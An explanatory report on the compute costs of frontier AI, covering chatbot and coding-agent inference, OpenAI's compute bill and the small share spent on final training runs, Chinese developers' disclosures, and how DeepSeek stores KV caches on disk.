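# What it costs to run frontier AI: storage, inference hardware and agent environments across regions

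## What it takes to run a large model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text using billions or trillions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Computing is the largest expense for companies that build frontier models. Chips and the time to run them account for 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

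Most of that money goes on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. An accelerator's most expensive component is its high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory. At full load, an accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Ordinary programs run on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in any laptop or server. A model's operator is the company that runs it for users, whether or not that company developed the model or owns the chips.

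### A chatbot request

When a person asks a chatbot to summarise a long document, the request usually goes to a nearby data centre, because large operators run copies of the same model in several regions. A region is a geographic area in which a cloud company operates one or more data centres as a unit. At the data centre, a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming work, picks a machine with room. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay from sending a request to another region at up to 200 milliseconds, which is small compared with the seconds or tens of seconds that a full reply often takes.

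Software then splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In the first phase of inference, prefill, the model reads all the input tokens in parallel and saves intermediate results for each one in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values") to avoid computing them again. In the second phase, decode, the model writes the output one token at a time, reading from the cache for each token. Software converts the new tokens back into text and streams it to the user as the model produces them.

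Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long a rack of 72 linked Nvidia accelerators takes to serve a request to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, meaning that others can download its trained parameters and run them. The request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack reads all of them from high-bandwidth memory for every token of output. Each reading takes a little under a millisecond, so a lone user would occupy the rack for about 870 milliseconds. But one reading serves every user in the same batch, so in a batch of 870 users each accounts for only about 1.5 milliseconds. Beyond that size, arithmetic becomes the limit and larger batches save no more time per user. These are ideal figures, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of the rack's output by more than a third after checking it against measured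 runs, but that correction is small compared with the difference between a full rack and a nearly empty one.

### A coding-agent task

An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it finishes a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request. The model first outputs a tool call, a shell command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

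In the version Bolin describes, those commands run on the user's own computer, which the user pays for. An operator that hosts the agent has to supply a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent runs programs. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the model runs on an accelerator server and the sandbox on a physically separate machine, with every command and result crossing the network between them.

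Each query contains the whole history so far, which could make long tasks very expensive. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a task of 100 steps produces 100,000 tokens of history, but a model that started afresh at each step would have to read about five million tokens in total. Codex avoids this by only adding to the end of the prompt, so that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. An operator that has kept the KV cache can then prefill only the new tokens, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. Bolin notes that changing the list of tools partway through a conversation breaks the exact match, and the model must then read the history again.

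*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code from 43 developers. On average, one user request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. A few very long tasks raise these averages, and the median request led to only two tool calls. The median model call took 119,000 tokens from the cache, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. Overall, 95.7 per cent of input tokens came from the cache.

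The developers in that sample used the agents for their own research, so their habits may not be typical. But Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found a similar pattern in 393 Claude Code sessions at SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm: a median input of 142,000 tokens, a median output of 444, and 3.84 seconds between model calls. *CacheWise* (2026), which also draws on data from Claude Code users, calculates that without a cache shared across turns, the ratio of tokens read to tokens written would be about 21 times that of chatbots. Chatbots and agents are less distinct than these figures suggest, since even enterprise chat in Microsoft 365 makes 2.49 model calls per user turn, against 9.38 for Microsoft's "deep research" agent, according to *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026).

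While a tool runs, the accelerator can serve other users, but the sandbox is busy. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed a coding agent on two machines. Running its programs took 25 to 38 per cent of the total time on the machine with the slower accelerator and up to 65 per cent on the one with the faster accelerator, because a faster model increases the CPU's share of the time. They used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and a slower frontier model would reduce that share. The need for memory is harder to dispute. Chang and colleagues measured sandboxes that used up to 28 gigabytes of memory in a single session, and in production they saw sessions sit idle for minutes or hours between steps while still holding their files and conversation.

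### What the operator needs once, and what it needs again

The two walk-throughs draw on the same six resources, in quantities that depend on different things.

| Resource | Once per model | For each user or session | For each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Training and experiments | Prefill of new input, decode of each reply | Enough to run at least one copy |
| High-bandwidth memory | Working space during training | KV cache of the live request | A full set of weights for every running copy |
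| CPUs | Sandboxes for training agents | Sandboxes and tools | Load balancers and other routing software |
| Disks | Master copy of the weights | Saved KV cache, sandbox files | Local copy of the weights |
| Networks | Links between chips in training | Traffic between user, model and sandbox | Links between chips and to other regions |
| Power | Electricity for the training run | Electricity for each token and tool call | A grid connection large enough for the peak |

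The last column shows why a new region is expensive before it has any customers. In Epoch AI's example, the weights take up 500 gigabytes of memory whether the region has one user or a thousand, while each additional user adds only a KV cache of about 280 megabytes.

An operator can own the hardware, reserve it from a cloud company for years, or rent it by the hour. Xia and colleagues report that Amazon charges $37.56 an hour for a server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators on a three-year reservation, and $98.32 on demand. They also cite an estimate that owning can save up to 46.3 per cent over time compared with reserving. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind can use only part of its parent company's enormous fleet.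 Figures for compute ownership and compute use therefore differ, and neither shows who operates a given model. A firm that has never trained a model can operate one by renting a server and downloading an open-weight model.

### The bill

A simple identity covers the cost of all this to a company that both develops and operates a model:

*total compute cost = final training + experiments + serving + stored data + agent environments + spare capacity*

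Final training is the run that produces the released model. Experiments are the rest of research and development: trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) stress this distinction in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* because people who quote "the cost of training" a model often mean only the final run, which accounted for roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Serving is inference for users. Stored data is whatever the operator keeps between requests, such as saved KV caches and copies of the weights on disk. The contents of high-bandwidth memory during a request count as serving because the price of the accelerator already includes that memory. Agent environments are the CPUs, memory and disks of sandboxes, during both training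 and use.

Final training is a one-off cost for each model because it produces a file, which the developer can copy to other machines for almost nothing. Serving more users requires no further training, but every reply requires its own prefill and decode. If *T* is the cost of final training and experiments, *n* the number of replies over the model's life and *s* the cost of serving one reply, the average cost of a reply is *T*/*n* + *s*. Heavy use shrinks *T*/*n* towards zero. It also lowers *s* through fuller batches, but only down to a floor set by the hardware, after which the total serving cost rises in proportion to use. An operator of somebody else's open-weight model pays *s* but not *T*. A frontier developer pays *T* once per model, but will soon be paying to train a successor.

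Spare capacity is hardware that the operator pays for but does not use. Demand in any one region rises by day and falls by night, so an operator that reserves enough accelerators for the busiest hour has more than it needs the rest of the time. Reserving may still be cheaper. At the Amazon prices above, a reserved server costs less than an on-demand one if it is busy more than about 38 per cent of the time, and it is already available when demand jumps.

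### Measures of capacity

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a count of chips doesn't show how much computing power a fleet has. The usual unit is instead the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed as the fleet. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it as the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the H100's figure and multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds.

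Companies more often state their capacity in gigawatts, or billions of watts, of electrical power. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power grew about ninefold or tenfold in those two years, while computing capacity grew about seventeenfold because newer chips do more computing per watt. A gigawatt powered roughly half a million H100-equivalents at the start of the period and 900,000 at the end. The exact ratio is uncertain because Epoch AI had to model which chips OpenAI was renting, but there is little doubt that it rose. A contract for a given number of gigawatts therefore provides more computing the later the chips arrive.

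Both units miss much of what an operator needs. The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic, so disks and the CPUs that run sandboxes count as zero. It also doesn't capture how well accelerators serve agents, which depends partly on their memory and the links between them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for arithmetic. A gigawatt figure for a whole site includes the electricity for CPUs and disks but doesn't separate it from other uses, and two sites with the same supply can differ widely in how many sandboxes they can run or how many saved conversations they can hold. Estimates in dollars can have the same gap. Epoch AI puts the component cost of accelerators from four chip designers at roughly $53 billion for 2025, excluding host CPUs, storage, networking, cooling,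 land and buildings.

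## OpenAI's compute bill and the small share spent on final training runs

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that $5 billion of that went on research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $480 million, which is just under a tenth of the research and development spending and 7 per cent of the total.

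### How Epoch AI made the 2024 estimate

The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had amortised the research cost, spreading it over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the $1 billion to get the amount spent in 2024. With a three-year period, research and development would come to $6 billion and final runs to 8 per cent of it, so the assumption matters little. The documents predate the last quarter of 2024, so their figures for that quarter are projections.

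OpenAI does not publish the cost of its final runs, so Epoch AI estimated it model by model. It counted models released up to the end of March 2025, because models usually come out some months after training. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and other evidence that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million, most of the total for all models. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the research budget.

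For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and converted it into dollars. Denain and Wu give the formula:

*cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 25 per cent utilisation (the fraction of peak speed a chip achieves in practice), a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would need about 22 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $45 million, less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing that year.

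The bill excludes the inference Microsoft ran on OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot and the Azure service for developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI received 20 per cent of the revenue from these products and did not pay for the computing. It has received none of the revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026. Epoch AI thinks this inference may require up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. Another of its analyses, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), sets an upper bound of half. Adding a quarter to the 2024 bill to cover this inference would raise inference's share of the total from 26 to 41 per cent.

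OpenAI's own serving may have cost more than $1.8 billion. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published by the journalist Ed Zitron in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reports leaked figures of $546.8 million for the first quarter of 2024 and $748.3 million for the second. Even if spending had stayed at the second-quarter level for the rest of the year, the total would have been $2.8 billion, or 36 per cent of the bill. A higher serving cost would not change the final runs' share of research spending.

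### The bill in 2025

OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, when it reached 1.9 gigawatts. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), compares capacity with annualised revenue, which was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. Friar argues that revenue follows available compute and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. But the figures would look the same if OpenAI had rented more compute as its revenue grew, and much of the capacity was not serving customers.

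OpenAI did not say what its gigawatt figures cover. Epoch AI puts a 90 per cent probability on their covering only the computing equipment, not cooling and other overheads. As a check, it converted OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 into chips at market rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from the power figures. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

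Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that research and inference each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The research firm Sacra puts inference at $8.4 billion, or 52 per cent of OpenAI's cloud spending. *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, an article on the news site The Decoder, cites a report by The Information that inference costs quadrupled that year. Demand had exceeded OpenAI's forecasts, and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice.

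OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a smaller shift towards inference. Zitron published the main line items in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and people familiar with the matter confirmed the 2025 figures to the Financial Times for *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
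| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5× |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8× |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5× |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2× |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7× |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 2.7× |

Research and development includes salaries as well as computing. Companies usually record the cost of serving customers under cost of revenue, which grew only slightly faster than research and development. OpenAI also paid Microsoft more for research and development ($10.59 billion, or 64% of the two combined) than for cost of revenue ($6.05 billion, or 36%). Inference may account for less than that 36%, because cost of revenue probably includes the share of its revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

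These figures are hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with an even split. OpenAI also rented compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, and the published line items do not show what it was used for. Sacra's inference figure is larger than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue, so if both are right, OpenAI booked some of its inference spending under other headings. That spending may include serving free users, which some companies treat as a marketing expense, though only $527 million of Microsoft's charges came under sales and marketing. In an earlier analysis, *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Epoch AI assumed that inference took 40 per cent of OpenAI's compute. An inference share between 35 and 50 per cent fits most of the evidence for 2025, and "roughly even" is at the top of that range.

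The accounts also show a net loss of about $39 billion, but roughly $30 billion of it was a non-cash charge linked to OpenAI's previous legal structure. Under that structure, investors held convertible rights instead of ordinary shares, and accounting rules treated those rights as a liability that grew with OpenAI's valuation. The Financial Times' source put the loss at $8 billion without non-cash items. Those items include computing credits from Microsoft, so the $8 billion excludes some computing that OpenAI used but did not pay for in cash.

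### Spending in 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, about three times as much as in 2025. It spent roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Outside forecasters that Epoch AI cites expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. OpenAI had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States by April, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), but most of that had not yet been built.

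OpenAI's longer-term plans have also grown. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation from July lists $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan notes that the later figure also covers "infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

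OpenAI's revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the latest reported, from $6.7 billion in the second, while its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Adjusted costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, up from $16.8 billion. A quarter of Brockman's $50 billion, or $12.5 billion, would be about 60 per cent of the third-quarter costs. OpenAI has not said how it divided the computing between research and inference.

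### The same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai

Few developers disclose enough for anyone to repeat the 2024 calculation. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both release most of their models openly, which makes the training runs easier to estimate. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over one year with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later. They ran the cost formula 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip prices and any undisclosed training figures.

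MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing, 22.6 per cent of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12.3 per cent going to final runs. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, which is a lower limit because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosure covers only computing bought from other companies, so its full research computing bill was larger.

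All three companies spent most of their research money on something other than the released models, which is enough to show that OpenAI in 2024 was not a special case. The pattern held even though OpenAI's research budget was more than twenty times the size of either of the others, and it operates in a different country with a different business. Final runs would account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look at results.

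Three companies are too few to show whether imitators need fewer experiments. In theory they should, because they can read what the leaders publish or train on the output of the leaders' models. MiniMax seems to fit this theory, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to use as training data. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's without Hailuo. The figures also can't show a trend, because they cover only one year for each company.

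The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai both spent much less on inference than on research. Inference made up 21 per cent of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 5 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half, according to figures Epoch AI took from their prospectuses. Anthropic's share for the year was about 40 per cent. MiniMax and Z.ai had revenues of only $53 million and $27 million in those periods. A developer has to pay for research before it has many users, so a low inference share can simply mean the company is young.

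### Will inference come to dominate?

One might expect inference to make up most of the bill as use grows, since only inference recurs with every reply. The philosopher Toby Ord adds an argument based on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. He observes that it helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his case and replies to it.

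Ord also compares the returns on inference and reinforcement learning, using two charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because that gain is about half as large, it would take 10,000 times more training compute to match 100 times more inference compute. A developer facing those returns would rather spend more compute on inference, which moves the cost from training to use.

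Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks need longer outputs but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better training algorithm can make the curve much steeper. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later.

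Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the real fall in costs may be slower. Cheaper tasks make inference less of a burden for each user, but total spending also depends on how many tasks people run and which models they choose. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI expects lower costs to make more work worth doing. Axios reports in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that usage is already rising faster than costs are falling. Users also tend to move to the newest models instead of paying less for last year's capability.

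According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. If the cost of a token fell by two-thirds in that time, spending on inference would grow 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in OpenAI's total compute spending at about threefold a year, so the share spent on inference would barely change. Inference will make up most of OpenAI's compute spending only if it keeps growing faster than research, as it probably did in 2025.

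In early 2026, OpenAI projected that it would spend $32 billion on training that year, apparently including experiments, according to The Decoder. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference, which would be 31 per cent of the combined total. Through 2030, OpenAI expected training to take nearly $440 billion, or about two-thirds, of the $665 billion it planned to spend on training and running models.

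Those plans could easily be wrong, since demand in 2025 exceeded the forecasts. As a rough check, the July presentation puts 2026 revenue at about $36 billion. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving, was 33 per cent in 2025, and the company expects at least 52 per cent in future. At those margins, serving would cost between $17 billion and $24 billion in 2026, or 35 to 48 per cent of the $50 billion budget, which is more than OpenAI projected. The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI's own compute spending is split about evenly between serving and research, or tilted towards research.

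Research can remain the larger part of OpenAI's compute bill only while gross profit or investors pay for it. A developer with revenue *R* and gross margin *m* spends (1 − *m*)*R* on serving and has at most *mR* left for everything else. Without outside money, its research budget can match its inference budget only if *m* is at least one half. At OpenAI's 2025 margin, inference would have to be at least two-thirds of the compute bill. At a margin of 67 per cent, the top of the range OpenAI expects, research could be up to twice as large as inference if nothing went to salaries or marketing. OpenAI's quarterly loss is still larger than its revenue, so investors are paying for much of the research. If they stopped before margins improved, OpenAI would have to cut research until inference was the larger part of the bill.

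If research and inference were even at OpenAI in 2025, adding Microsoft's serving of OpenAI's models at Epoch AI's high estimate would raise inference to 60 per cent of the computing behind those models. Part of the research budget also pays for inference, because models spend much of their time generating output during reinforcement learning and synthetic data production. A developer that divides its money evenly between research and inference may therefore still need most of its accelerators to be good at inference.

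## How DeepSeek stores the working memory of long conversations

Keeping an agent's KV cache between steps lets the operator skip most of the prefill, but the saved cache takes up memory or disk space. The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, stores this cache. V4.1-Flash, the newer model, needs about an eighth of the disk space that V4 needs for the same conversations.

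### How the cache grows

In each layer of a language model, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, compares it with a key for each earlier token, and combines the values of the tokens whose keys match best. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay valid as the conversation grows, provided the earlier text does not change.

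In the standard design, the size of the cache in bytes is:

*tokens × layers × heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number*

Heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the factor of 2 accounts for each token needing both a key and a value. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 28 layers with 8 heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. That comes to 114,688 bytes per token, the figure in *Building py-kvcache* (2026). At 100,000 tokens, the cache would take up 11.5 gigabytes, almost twice the size of the model's weights.

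Larger and newer models often have smaller caches because their designers have found ways to store less for each token. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives a figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and *An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) gives figures for two larger DeepSeek models.

| Model | Bytes per token | Gigabytes per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
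| Llama 3.2 3B | 114,688 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 90,000 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48,400 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 10,000 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.09 |

The V4-Flash figure is four times the V4.1-Flash figure, the ratio DeepSeek reports. The last two rows leave out a part of the cache that does not grow with the conversation. In every row, a conversation ten times as long needs ten times the space.

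### From accelerator memory to disks

*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly at DeepSeek, reports on recorded sessions of agents working on coding tasks. The average session had 157 model calls, and the average call had a context of 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new. Over such a session, the model would prefill about 5.1 million tokens without a cache, compared with about 67,000 with a complete one.

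The cache has to be in high-bandwidth memory while the model uses it. While the agent runs a tool or waits for its user, the operator can move the cache to cheaper storage. The next tier down is host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a server's CPUs. Below that are solid-state drives (SSDs), which are slower but hold far more.

Quilici and colleagues measured how much the upper two tiers contribute when a server runs V4-Pro. On eight Nvidia B300 accelerators, high-bandwidth memory had room for about 43 million tokens of cache. With 384 agents running at once, it already held 91 per cent of input tokens, and host memory held another 1.4 per cent. The older B200 has a third less high-bandwidth memory, but the weights take up the same space, which left room for only 22 million tokens. With 196 agents, high-bandwidth memory held only 73 per cent of input tokens, and host memory held nearly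 20 per cent. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4, using host memory raised output by 81.7 per cent compared with recomputing the cache that no longer fitted.

The median request in these runs had 88,000 tokens of input, so 43 million tokens is enough for about 490 of them. A server can therefore keep a few hundred active conversations in its fastest memory, but not those of everyone who might return hours later or the next day. Mooncake, which Moonshot AI built for its Kimi models, addressed this by pooling the host memory of many servers. Wu and colleagues use SSDs instead, both for public services and for reinforcement learning. They argue that host memory is too expensive for the huge number of conversations a public service has to hold. Host memory is also scarce during reinforcement learning, because the training software fills much of it with its own data while agents are still generating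 long conversations.

*Gandalf* (Irawan, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates that two one-day records of Claude Code use at SemiAnalysis would have produced 81 and 98 terabytes of cache on Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and 199 and 240 terabytes on Kimi K3, a much larger one. The active conversations alone needed up to 8.6 terabytes, more than a server's host memory can practically hold. The paper also considers hard disks, which don't wear out from writing in the way SSDs do. But reads as well as writes count towards a hard disk's rated workload, and agents read each entry many times. For the same budget and speed, hard disks would fail sooner than SSDs once each entry had been read three times.

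Reading caches from disk puts a heavy load on the network. In most large systems, some machines do prefill and others do decode, and only the prefill machines load saved caches. Their links to storage fill up while the decode machines' links go unused. DualPath sends part of the cache through the decode machines, which pass it to the prefill machines over the faster network between accelerators. This nearly doubled the number of requests the system could serve. The problem is getting worse because accelerators' computing speed has grown much faster than their network bandwidth. Wu and colleagues calculate that the ratio of bandwidth to computing speed fell by a factor of 14.4 between Nvidia's Ampere and Blackwell generations.

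### What V4 keeps on disk

DeepSeek-V4 has two kinds of cache entry. Global entries cover the whole conversation in compressed form. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and others merge every 128. Sliding-window entries cover only the most recent 128 tokens, but they are uncompressed, which gives the model an exact view of the latest text. Every layer has its own sliding-window entries.

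While a conversation is running, the window takes up a small, fixed amount of memory. Saving it is harder because a later request may match only part of a stored conversation. If two users ask different questions about the same document, the second request can reuse the global entries for the document, but it also needs the window as it was at the end of the document. Saving window entries for every token would cover all such cases but take up about eight times as much space as the global entries.

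*DeepSeek-V4* describes three strategies:

- **Full caching** saves the window entries for every token. The model recomputes nothing, but a resumed conversation reads only the last 128 tokens' worth, so the system writes a great deal of data that it never uses.
- **Periodic checkpointing** saves one window at regular intervals. The model loads the latest one before the point where the request resumes and recomputes the tokens after it. With an interval of 1,280 tokens, for example, it would save a tenth as much as full caching and recompute 640 tokens on average.
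- **Zero caching** saves no window entries and rebuilds them when needed. Each layer's entries depend on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below, so the model has to go back 128 tokens for every layer. V4-Flash has 43 layers, which makes 5,504 tokens.

An agent that adds 429 tokens per step would do nearly 13 times as much work rebuilding the window as reading its new input. DeepSeek found that zero caching required too much computation for production. It instead saved the window at the end of the prompt and the end of the output in each turn, so that users could regenerate an answer or continue the conversation. Agents take many short turns, each of which added windows to the store, and these windows eventually took up nearly half its capacity. DeepSeek made the store large enough to keep both kinds of entry for more than 72 hours under typical workloads.

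### How V4.1-Flash cuts the store to an eighth

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, has about twice as many parameters as V4-Flash but a much smaller cache, partly because its layers share global entries. Of its 40 layers, 38 use global entries, but only four compute their own, and the other 34 reuse those of an earlier layer. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps one for each token, so the model stores an average of 2.5 global entries per token.

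The entries are also smaller. Each contains 512 numbers for attention and another 128 that help the model find the entries relevant to the current token. V4.1-Flash stores all of them in four bits each, whereas V4 used mostly eight bits for the larger part. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, so small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. DeepSeek simulated the rounding late in training so the model could adapt, and reports only a marginal loss of performance. Including scaling factors, the two parts take 288 and 68 bytes, or 356 in total. Multiplying this by 2.5 gives 890 bytes per token, the figure DeepSeek reports for the global cache in high-bandwidth memory.

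The third change concerns the sliding window, whose entries stay at eight bits because rounding harms them more. V4.1-Flash no longer writes these entries to disk and instead keeps them for a few minutes in a shared pool that takes up 10 per cent of each machine's host memory. DeepSeek made this change because it noticed that conversations reuse window entries only within minutes and that the next turn makes them obsolete, while global entries can be useful for days.

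If a user returns after the window has expired, the model reprocesses the last 128 tokens instead of 128 for every layer. The rebuilt window is approximate because the replay ignores the influence of earlier tokens, so later entries can differ slightly depending on where the conversation resumed. In its tests, DeepSeek found little effect on response quality.

Removing window entries from the disk nearly halves the store, and the remaining global entries take up a quarter of the space they did in V4-Flash. Together, the two changes shrink the store to about an eighth of its previous size. DeepSeek now guarantees that global entries stay available for at least 72 hours.

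### An illustrative store

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator serves ten million agent sessions a day, each 200,000 tokens long, and keeps every cache for three days. At 890 bytes per token, each session takes 178 megabytes, a day's sessions take 1.78 petabytes (1,780 terabytes), and three days' sessions take about 5.3 petabytes. At V4-Flash's rate, three days' sessions would take about 43 petabytes. Storing one copy on 30-terabyte SSDs would take 178 drives at the first rate and more than 1,400 at V4-Flash's.

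The calculation assumes that global entries take the same space on disk as in high-bandwidth memory, which should be roughly true. The eightfold difference is less certain for any one session, because the space V4-Flash used for window entries depended on the number of turns. The saving would be smaller for a single question about a long document than for a coding task with hundreds of steps.

SSDs wear out after a limited amount of writing. Irawan and colleagues calculate that storing the caches from the Claude Code records would wear out even a 30-terabyte drive in less than a year, while the normal warranty is five years. Nvidia's serving software, Dynamo, reduces writing by saving an entry only after its second use. Irawan and colleagues' system, Gandalf, keeps short-lived entries in host memory and gives long-lived ones priority on the SSD, much as V4.1-Flash does. Gandalf made drives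 last 7.3 times as long on average, with almost no loss of cache hits.

Wear would be less of a problem in a store like the one above. The drive in Irawan and colleagues' calculation takes in several times its own capacity every day. A store that keeps everything for three days fills each drive only once in that time, because it needs room for three days of writes. Many data-centre SSDs can take one full write a day throughout their warranty, so they would last unless the drives' internal copying at least tripled the amount of writing.

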